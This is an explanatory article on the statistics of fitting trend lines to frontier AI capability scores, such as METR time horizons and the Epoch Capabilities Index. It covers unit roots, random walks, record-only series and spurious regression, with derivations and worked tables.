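# Fitting log-linear trends to frontier AI scores when the series may have a unit root

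## What a capability trend line assumes, and what a unit root is

A capability trend line is a straight line through the best AI test scores over time, which forecasters extend to predict later scores. They usually fit it by least squares to the logarithm of a score, or to an index that already behaves like a logarithm, and the result is a log-linear fit. The scores form a frontier series, in which each score was a record when it appeared and is dated by the release of the AI model that set it.

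The fit gives a rate of progress and, in most published versions, an error range around the forecast. The rate depends mainly on how much the scores rose and over what time. The error range depends on whether later scores return to the line after an AI model lands above or below it, which is harder to see on a chart. If they do, past scatter is a fair guide to future scatter. If they instead continue from wherever the last score landed, the series has a unit root. Misses then accumulate, and a forecaster can have the slope about right while being much too sure of it.

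### Two measures of capability

METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran each model about eight times per task and fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI can work alone, and that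 AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per AI model. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for combining benchmarks. Each model gets a capability, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score follows an S-curve in the gap between capability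 and difficulty. Estimating these values together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI then fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Old scores can also shift slightly when new results are added.

A ten-point gain on the ECI is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so forecasters fit the line to the index itself rather than to its logarithm. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Fitting a straight line to the ECI is therefore much like fitting one to the logarithm of the horizon.

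### What comes out of a fit

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per unit of time, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or a 3.4-fold increase each year. METR (2026) estimated 196.5 days on a larger set of tasks. By extending the line, Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

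Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 record ECI scores from o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5, June 2026). The line rises 14 points a year. Extended to 1 January 2027, it reaches 170.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 166.2 to 176.4.

These two ranges measure different things. Kwa and colleagues redrew the task families, tasks and individual attempts 10,000 times, keeping the AI models and their release dates fixed. Their range shows how much the slope might have changed if METR had picked other tasks. Epoch refitted its line on 500 resampled versions of the index and added the scatter of AI models around each refitted line. Epoch's formula uses the same amount of scatter at every date, so the interval widens from 8.0 points in June 2026 to 10.1 in January 2027 only because the refitted lines spread apart. Epoch offers the interval as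 a range for the next record. Constant scatter is a fairly mild assumption over a month or two, but a strong one over several years because it rules out errors that accumulate.

### Two equations with the same slope

Write $y_t$ for the ECI, or for the logarithm of the time horizon, at time $t$, and let $t$ count equal steps such as months. (Real records arrive at irregular dates, which complicates the fitting but not the definitions.) There are two simple ways to add noise to a steady trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set them side by side in a study of the costs of 53 technologies. The first is the ordinary regression line:

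$$y_t = a + bt + e_t$$

Here $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the slope, and $e_t$ is the error at time $t$. In the simplest version each error is an independent draw with mean zero, so a large one in March has no bearing on April. The second equation builds each value from the one before it:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

This is a random walk with drift. The drift, $\mu$, is the average change per step, and $n_t$ is an independent shock with mean zero. No trend line appears in the equation, but one comes out when it is applied repeatedly from a starting value $y_0$:

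$$y_1 = y_0 + \mu + n_1$$

$$y_2 = y_1 + \mu + n_2 = y_0 + 2\mu + n_1 + n_2$$

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + (n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_t)$$

The last line has the same form as the regression equation, with intercept $y_0$ and slope $\mu$, except that the sum of all shocks so far replaces the single error. Each shock stays in that sum permanently. If each shock has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum has variance $t\sigma^2$, so the typical distance from the line grows with the square root of time. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecast errors therefore grow with the length of the forecast, even for someone who knows the drift exactly.

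A series is stationary if its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given distance apart do not depend on the date. A rising capability series is not stationary under either equation, because its mean goes up. The equations differ in what makes it stationary. Under the regression equation, subtracting the line $a + bt$ leaves only the errors, so the series is trend-stationary. Subtracting a line from the random walk still leaves the running sum, whose variance keeps growing. What works there is the first difference, the change from one observation to the next:

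$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + n_t$$

The changes have a constant mean and a constant variance, and so the random walk is difference-stationary.

### The dial between them

The two equations are the ends of one scale. Let $u_t$ be the distance of the series from its line at time $t$, and suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of it carries over to the next step:

$$u_t = \rho u_{t-1} + n_t$$

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). At $\rho = 0$ nothing carries over and the errors are independent. When $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, a miss fades, with a fraction $\rho^k$ of it remaining after $k$ steps. At $\rho = 1$ all of it remains, and substituting $u_t = y_t - a - bt$ gives $y_t = y_{t-1} + b + n_t$, which is the random walk with drift $b$. The name "unit root" comes from the AR(1)'s characteristic equation, $m - \rho = 0$, whose root is $\rho$. The series has a unit root when $\rho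 = 1$.

Take a time horizon that doubles every seven months and stands at one hour on the trend line today. A new AI model comes out at two hours, one doubling above the line. If no further shocks follow, these are the horizons to expect, in hours:

| Months from now | Trend line | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 per month | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 8 |
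| 21 | 8 | 8 | 8.6 | 16 |
| 28 | 16 | 16 | 16.6 | 32 |

With independent errors, the surprise does not affect later scores, so the 16-hour mark still arrives in month 28. Because a record cannot go down, the return to trend in a frontier series would appear as a plateau, with the two-hour record standing for about seven months until the trend line reached it. With a unit root, the 16-hour mark arrives in month 21, and all the other thresholds ahead also arrive seven months early. The time gained is the size of the shock divided by the slope. On the ECI, which rises 14 points a year, a lasting five-point surprise therefore brings later thresholds forward by a little over four months.

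The column for 0.9 shows why the exact value of $\rho$ matters. A miss that shrinks by a tenth each month takes over half a year to halve. In a short record, it would be hard to tell from a permanent miss, but it brings the 16-hour mark forward by less than two weeks.

Kwa and colleagues found o3 above their long-run trend (p = 0.006) and suggested that growth in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster. When an unusually good model appears, a steeper slope looks the same as a passing error or a lasting jump, but the forecast depends on which one it is. A forecaster who treats o3's lead as permanent starts from its 110 minutes, needs about 6.5 doublings to reach 167 hours, and at 207 days per doubling gets there around the end of 2028. Expecting the lead to fade means starting from the lower trend line, which gives a later date.

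The ECI has a miss in the other direction. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.3 in October 2025, about 2.1 points below Epoch's line, or roughly eight weeks behind the trend. The next record, Gemini 3 Pro in November, was 1.0 below, and GPT-5.2 Pro in December was back on the line. This is weaker evidence of a fading error than it seems, because Epoch fitted the line to all 13 scores, including the later ones, and least squares places a line so that the misses above and below it cancel out.

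Some of the shortfall may be measurement error. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.9 to 152.5, which barely includes the trend value. An error in measuring one AI model does not make the next one weaker, so this part of a miss should fade. A new training method that later models also use should have a lasting effect. A capability series could easily contain both, with measurement error added to an underlying level that follows a random walk. It would still have a unit root because the lasting effects never fade, but the measurement error would make it seem to return to its trend line more than it does.

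### Three meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians warn that a regression on a series with a unit root can be spurious. For a capability trend, "spurious" could mean that there is no trend, that the slope is wrong, or that the stated certainty is wrong.

The claim that there is no trend is the easiest to reject. The time horizon grew about 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3, nearly twelve doublings, and a random walk with zero drift would be extremely unlikely to rise that far, even though a line through a stretch of one can have a steep slope and a high R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) by accident. Scores have also risen among AI models that never held the record, which answers the better objection that a series of records can only rise, even when nothing underneath it is improving. Google's Gemma 4 31B was well behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026, but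 it scored 142.4 on the ECI, 16 points above the 126.2 that made GPT-4 the leader in March 2023.

A unit root does not bias the fitted slope. The shocks have mean zero, so the average path of the random walk is a straight line with slope $\mu$, and a least-squares fit is right on average. It can still be well off in the one history we observe. Measurement error is a separate problem, and it seems to affect the slope less than the levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. It is less clear whether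 equal slopes mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A unit root mainly makes a fitted trend seem more certain than it is. When errors are independent, each score adds new evidence about the trend. In a random walk, each score also contains all the earlier shocks, so 13 scores that lie close to a line provide much less evidence about its slope than 13 independent readings would. The usual standard errors ignore this dependence, and a forecast range that assumes constant scatter around the line leaves out the future shocks that will accumulate.

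Farmer and Lafond judged most of their cost series, often only 15 or 20 points long, much too short for unit root tests to be effective in choosing an equation. Epoch's series is even shorter, at 13 points. Farmer and Lafond compared forecasts instead, and the random walk was more accurate on average than the regression line, especially over short periods. The prices of things like solar panels are only a loose precedent for AI scores, but this result is a good reason not to assume by default that errors fade.

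## Choosing the scores, the scale and the dates

Whether a capability series seems to have a unit root depends partly on how the forecaster prepares it. Using an unsuitable scale, keeping only record scores, or filling in values for the days between releases can make temporary errors look permanent.

The worked example is Epoch AI's September 2026 series of 13 record ECI scores. It covers reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones.

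| Model | Release date | Days since last record | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | – | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 104 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 55 | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 58 | 150.00 | none (fixed) |
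| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 61 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 42 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 47 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 |

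### From percentages to a straight-line scale

Percentage scores do not suit a straight line, because they cannot go above 100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the S-curve behind the ECI:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should score 25% on it, a model at 145 should score 48%, and a model at 150 should score 72%. After that, each point of capability adds less. Between 160 and 165, the expected score rises only from 96% to 98%.

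Suppose that seven models come out at equal intervals, with capabilities rising from 135 to 165 in steps of 5 and no noise. A straight line fitted to their ARC-AGI scores is too high for the first two models, too low for the next four and too high for the last, where it predicts 110%. The scale alone causes this pattern, but a series with a unit root also tends to stay on one side of its line for several observations in a row.

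Applying the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, to the formula above gives $\alpha(C-D)$, which rises in a straight line with capability. But the logit also magnifies errors near 0% and 100%. On ARC-AGI, the step from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while the step from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.3, so a few flawed questions can matter a great deal for a strong model. A score of 100% has no finite logit. Epoch clips scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting the index, and Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

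A benchmark's real floor and ceiling may not be 0% and 100%. Guessing earns some marks on a multiple-choice test, and no model can properly solve a question that contains a mistake. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of the maths benchmark FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so Epoch treats 57% as a perfect score. Without that correction, a model that had solved every valid problem would seem to have stopped improving at 57%.

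No transformation helps once every new model gets nearly everything right. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so a single benchmark might not last even the 21 months of the worked series.

Time horizons need a log scale for a similar reason. In the S-curve that METR fits, the logarithm of the horizon has the same role as capability in Epoch's formula. Errors in the horizon are also roughly proportional to its size, often a factor of two in each direction. That is a second or two for GPT-2, but many hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. The last few models would therefore largely determine a line fitted to the raw times.

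These scales still depend on assumptions about the shape of the curve. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the scores of six AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale, a gap between two models on the old test corresponded to nearly the same gap on the new one, with a ratio of 0.98. The ratio was 1.31 for raw percentages and 1.98 for their logarithms. When one test replaces another, progress may therefore seem to speed up or hold steady depending on the scale.

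### When old scores change

New results can change the ECI scores even of models that nobody has tested again, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 in the September data, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 162. Epoch has also changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version that estimates a probability distribution for each model's capability.

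Extending the series one score at a time is therefore risky. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If a forecaster added that score to the 13 in the table, any difference between the September and November versions of the index would look like a lasting jump in capability. It is safer to download the whole series again and note the date.

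METR's revisions have been larger. In January 2026 it expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the change lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The change also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The horizons changed by different factors. Costa compared seven models under both versions and found that a gap of one doubling between horizons in the old version became about 1.2 doublings in the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). The revision seems to have stretched the scale, which makes the slope steeper.

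METR did not measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 again, so its long-run trend joins old estimates for those three models to new estimates for later ones. The doubling time hardly changed, but the points fit the line slightly less closely. A join like this can create an artificial step in the series, which a forecaster could mistake for a permanent shock.

### Keeping only the records

METR fits its trend only to record-setting models, as its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains, and Epoch usually does the same with the ECI. The resulting series is a running maximum, so it is more likely to include lucky scores than unlucky ones.

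In the following example, true ability rises by one point a month and one model comes out each month. The tests score every model correctly except two, one of which scores 3 points too high and the other 3 points too low.

| Month | True ability | Measured score | Best score so far | Best score minus true ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 151 | 151 | 151 | 0 |
| 2 | 152 | 155 | 155 | +3 |
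| 3 | 153 | 153 | 155 | +2 |
| 4 | 154 | 154 | 155 | +1 |
| 5 | 155 | 155 | 155 | 0 |
| 6 | 156 | 153 | 155 | −1 |
| 7 | 157 | 157 | 157 | 0 |

The lucky score in month 2 remains the record until month 7. An error that affected one model now seems to fade gradually over three months, as it would in an autoregression. The equally large unlucky score in month 6 barely shows, because the old record still stands. A series of only new records would have entries for months 0, 1, 2 and 7, and would omit the unlucky model.

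The maximum also rises when developers simply release more models. Suppose that every model has a true ability of exactly 150, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. These are the average results:

| Models released | Best score so far | Records set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 151.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 151.5 | 2.9 |
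| 20 | 151.9 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 152.2 | 4.5 |

If developers released five models in the first year and 20 in the second, the frontier would rise by 0.8 points in the second year even if ability did not improve. With one release in the second year, it would rise by 0.1. This effect is far too small to explain the 25.8-point rise in the worked series. When ability is growing and releases come at a steady pace, the effect mostly adds a constant amount to the records, which leaves the slope unchanged. It matters more for departures from the line, which are only a point or two.

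GPT-5 Pro's 2.1-point shortfall, the largest miss in the series, shows how easily a small measurement error could change those departures. The model is in the series only because it scored 0.29 points more than GPT-5, and its 90% interval extends more than a point below GPT-5's score. If its measured score had been slightly lower, it would not have set a record, and the series would have 12 data points, without the one that looks most like a setback.

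Quiet periods drop out of the data in the same way, because a month without a record adds no data point. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.48. The strongest later releases in Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol (161.06) and Claude Opus 5 (161.59), fell just short of that. By 1 September the trend line had reached about 165.2, which put the best available score 2.7 points below it. This shortfall is larger than GPT-5 Pro's, but it does not appear among the 13 records.

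Each ECI score also contains a maximum, because when a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch takes the highest one on each benchmark. A model tested at many settings therefore has more chances of a lucky result. METR's series has gaps. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and as of May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When a record-setting model is missing, the next record looks like a larger jump after a longer wait.

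### Uneven dates

The gaps between records in the worked series range from 16 to 104 days and average 53. Treating the 13 records as equally spaced would distort any estimate of persistence. If 90% of a miss carries over from one month to the next, about 95% of it remains after 16 days and 70% after 104. In a random walk, the variance of the accumulated shocks would be 6.5 times as large over the longest gap as over the shortest.

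The dates should be release dates, because scores can appear much later. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its chart on 3 February 2026, 11 weeks after the model came out. Using the date it was added to the chart would have been equivalent to an error of about three points on the ECI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares each series in four ways to check whether its comparison of eight possible trend curves depends on how the series is prepared.

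| Mode | Data points | What happens to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Record on release | Each model that beat all earlier ones (13 in the worked series) | Most unlucky scores and all quiet periods disappear |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records | Low scores stay in, but differences between developers add scatter |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far on each day (636 in the worked series) | Each error repeats until the next record |
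| Daily interpolation | A point for each day on straight lines between records (also 636) | Each error blends gradually into the next |

The daily modes give every month the same weight. Epoch points out that, with interpolation, a burst of releases no longer automatically looks like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions held in all four modes. These are good reasons to use daily values when comparing the shapes of curves, but daily values are badly misleading for judging persistence.

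Suppose that records arrive every 53 days and that their errors are independent, so none of a miss carries over to the next record. If each error stays in place for 53 days, then 52 out of every 53 pairs of neighbouring days have identical errors. The correlation between one day's error and the next is therefore $1 - 1/53$, or 0.98. A forecaster who assumed a first-order autoregression and compounded that figure over 53 days would conclude that 36% of a miss survives until the next record. (The flat stretches also fall about two points behind the rising trend line before each new record, which adds a pattern of its own.)

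Interpolation makes this worse. With records $m$ days apart, the correlation between errors on neighbouring days is

$$\frac{2(m^2-1)}{2m^2+1}$$

When records are 53 days apart, interpolating between them gives the daily errors a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9995. Compounded over the gap, this implies that 97% of a deviation from the trend remains at the next record. The true figure is zero, because the errors at the records are independent. Interpolation makes them closely resemble a unit-root process.

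Daily interpolation also turns 13 observations into 636 without any new tests. A program that treats the daily values as independent will make the standard error of the slope about seven times smaller, since $\sqrt{636/13} \approx 7$. Interpolated values also contain information from the future. The value for 7 February 2025 is 143.65, halfway between the scores of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the best reasoning model was then o1, at 142.67, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out seven weeks later.

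To study persistence, it is better to keep the 13 records at their actual dates and let the carry-over depend on the length of each gap. Named releases are a useful second series because they can include models that score below the current record. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 six days after Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.06. That drop reflects a difference between two developers, so it is not a temporary fall in the frontier.

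### Errors that models share

Single measurements can be very uncertain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger set of tasks narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. The ends of that interval are still 2.1 doublings apart, or about nine months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

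The interval accounts for which tasks were chosen, but not for some choices in the analysis. When METR tried other reasonable success curves, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

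The estimate for Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to analysis choices because the model is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. As models approach that limit, the same choice can push several new estimates in the same direction. This would look like a bend in the trend or a run of lasting shocks, rather than noise that cancels out from one model to the next.

The ECI intervals are narrower but still wide compared with the steps between records. Among the 12 records that have intervals, the widths range from 2.8 to 6.4 points, while the average gain from one record to the next is 2.2. Some records might well be in the wrong order if the errors were independent, but models that take the same tests share some errors. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. METR makes the same point about time horizons, though it still sees little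 sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

One shared error comes from the way Epoch fixes the units. With $C_S$ and $C_G$ as the raw capability estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the index for any other model is

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_S}{C_G - C_S}$$

GPT-5 has no interval because the formula always gives it 150, but the raw estimate behind that score can still be wrong. Suppose the raw estimates exaggerate GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5%. The formula then understates every other model's distance from Sonnet, so Claude Fable 5 should be at 164.1 instead of 162.5, and the trend should rise 14.7 points a year instead of 14. This error would not show up in the scatter of the records, because they would lie just as close to a straight line.

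Other errors affect only models from the same period. Because benchmarks saturate, the scores of models released a few months apart tend to depend on the same hard tests. An error in the estimated difficulty of one of those tests can make several neighbouring models' scores too high or too low until newer benchmarks replace that test, which makes measurement error look persistent.

Adding more scores from the same source does not remove the errors they share. Costa assembled 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time horizon work. Those 52 results share tasks, procedures and fitting choices, so they are not 52 independent checks on the trend.

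Epoch's resampling deals with part of this problem. Each resampled version of the index contains a full set of scores, so errors that affect several models remain correlated when Epoch refits the line. Drawing a separate error for each model from its published interval would remove those correlations. The simulated scores would then scatter too much around the line, but the errors would largely average out in the slope, and the rate of progress would seem more certain than it is.

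## What happens when a straight line is fitted to a random walk

A line fitted to a random walk usually has a clear slope, even if the walk has no drift, and the slope's standard error is much too small. If the walk does drift, the slope is a fair estimate of the drift, but its standard error is still much too small. Economists worked out most of this between 1974 and 1988 while studying series such as prices and national income.

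### One random walk against another

In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long. They regressed one walk in each pair on the other and divided the estimated slope by its standard error, which is supposed to measure the estimate's typical error. If two variables are unrelated, this t-ratio should exceed about 2 in absolute value only 5% of the time. It did so in 77 of the 100 pairs.

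The average size of the t-ratio was 4.5, when it should have been 0.8. Granger and Newbold concluded that the standard error was too small by a factor of 5.6, so a researcher would need a t-ratio of about 11 to treat a slope as significant. Using several unrelated walks to explain another one produced more false positives. With five, the test found a relationship 96% of the time. When they regressed the changes in one walk on the changes in another, the rate fell to 8%, close to the correct 5%.

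They also tried random walks with independent noise added to each value, much like a capability series with measurement error. The test still found a relationship in 64% of the unrelated pairs, so measurement error does not remove the problem.

This happens because a random walk rarely ends near where it started. Over a given stretch, most walks mainly rise or mainly fall, and any two that do so will appear related. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) traces the finding to the statistician Udny Yule, who produced the same effect in the 1920s by shuffling packs of playing cards. His example from real data was the correlation between England's death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England.

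### A random walk against time

The explanatory variable in a capability trend is the date, which rises steadily and isn't random, but this does little to prevent misleading fits. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) found that regressing a driftless random walk on time gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the series is. They also found that the usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

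A result in Phillips, in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics*, helps to explain why a line fits so well. If $r$ runs from 0 at the start of a long random walk to 1 at its end, the path (suitably scaled) is a sum of smooth curves:

$$B(r) = \sqrt{2}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \xi_k \frac{\sin[(k-\tfrac12)\pi r]}{(k-\tfrac12)\pi}$$

where each $\xi_k$ is an independent random number from a normal distribution. The first curve is a quarter of a sine wave, which moves steadily in one direction and then levels off. Working out the variance of each term shows that this curve accounts for 81% of the walk's expected variation around its starting value. The second accounts for 9% and the third for 3%. A random walk is therefore mostly one long sweep with smaller movements on top, and a straight line can follow much of that sweep.

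The residuals also have a pattern. Least-squares residuals must average zero and have no correlation with time, so the series has to cross the fitted line at least twice. Because a random walk changes level slowly, it tends to spend a long stretch on one side of the line, then the other, then the first again. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that the residuals behave as though they contained a cycle, with its strongest period at 0.83 of the length of the sample, so the apparent cycle lengthens as the sample grows. For the 21 months of record ECI scores, the cycle would be about 17 months long. Fitting a line to a random walk is enough to produce such a cycle, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of chip generations or the time between big training runs.

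In their working paper on trend regressions, Nelson and Kang also found false correlations between pairs of random walks after removing a fitted line from each. AI researchers sometimes remove a time trend this way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) regresses benchmark scores on release date. The date accounted for from 47% of the variation in scores (on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics) to 72% (on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science). For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the residuals were positively correlated in all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71.

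The simplest explanation is that some models are better than others of the same age at nearly everything. But if the frontier had spent several months above its fitted line, models from those months would also tend to be above the line on all five tests. We can't distinguish these explanations from the residuals alone. AI scores have clearly risen, but an R² of 0.47 would be weak evidence of that, because a line fitted to a random walk with no trend has an R² almost as high on average.

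### How wrong the standard error is

For evenly spaced observations, it is possible to work out the size of the error exactly. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be a random walk with no drift, whose changes from one observation to the next are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares slope is

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,y_t}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}, \qquad \sum_t (t-\bar t)^2 = \frac{n(n^2-1)}{12}$$

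Each $y_t$ equals $y_1$ plus all the changes up to time $t$. Substituting this and collecting the terms for each change gives

$$\hat b = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} w_k\,(y_{k+1}-y_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{6k(n-k)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The weights add up to 1, so the fitted slope is a weighted average of the changes. Changes in the middle of the sample have the most weight. With 13 observations, each of the two middle changes counts 3.5 times as much as the first or last change.

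Because the changes are independent, the variance of the slope is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. The sum of $k^2(n-k)^2$ is $n(n^4-1)/30$, which leads to

$$\text{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{1.2\,\sigma^2(n^2+1)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The textbook formula starts from the residuals instead. On average, the squared distances of the walk from its own mean add up to $\sigma^2(n^2-1)/6$. The line accounts for the slope's variance times $n(n^2-1)/12$, or $\sigma^2(n^2+1)/10$. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected residual sum of squares:

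$$E(\text{RSS}) = \frac{\sigma^2(n^2-4)}{15}$$

To get a variance for the slope, the textbook formula divides the residual sum of squares by $n-2$ and then by $n(n^2-1)/12$. Its average value is therefore

$$\frac{0.8\,\sigma^2(n+2)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The true variance is larger than this by a factor of

$$\frac{1.5(n^2+1)}{n+2}$$

and the standard error is too small by the square root of that factor.

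The case of three observations can be checked by hand. If the two changes are $u$ and $v$, the fitted slope is $(u+v)/2$, with variance $\sigma^2/2$. The residual sum of squares is $(v-u)^2/6$, which averages $\sigma^2/3$. Dividing by $n-2=1$ and then by 2 (the sum of squared deviations of the dates) gives an average textbook variance of $\sigma^2/6$. The true variance is three times as large. The formulas above give the same three values at $n=3$.

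The next table shows how the results change with more observations. Slopes are per step, in units of $\sigma$. The textbook column is the square root of the average variance from the textbook formula.

| Observations | True standard error | Textbook standard error | Too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.408 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 0.306 | 0.074 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 0.200 | 0.031 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.009 | 12.1 |
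| 636 | 0.043 | 0.0014 | 30.8 |

With 13 observations, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true drift only about 40% of the time. With 100 observations, that falls to about 13%. Both figures are rough because they treat the textbook standard error as if it always equalled its average.

The factor keeps growing because the textbook formula treats each observation as new information. Sampling the same stretch of a random walk ten times as often doesn't change where the walk starts and ends, so the extra observations add hardly any information about its yearly drift. The textbook standard error still shrinks to about a third of its previous size. The last row of the table is for a walk observed daily over a period as long as the ECI series.

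The derivation may also explain why Nelson and Kang reported that the residuals had only about 14% as much variation as the original series, when an R² of 0.44 implies 56%. R² measures the original variation from the sample mean, but the 14% figure probably measures it from the walk's starting value. Measured that way, the expected variation is about $\sigma^2 n^2/2$ in a long series, and the residuals have $\sigma^2 n^2/15$, which is 13% of it. On either measure, the residuals make the shocks look much less important than they were, because the line accounts for much of the variation they caused.

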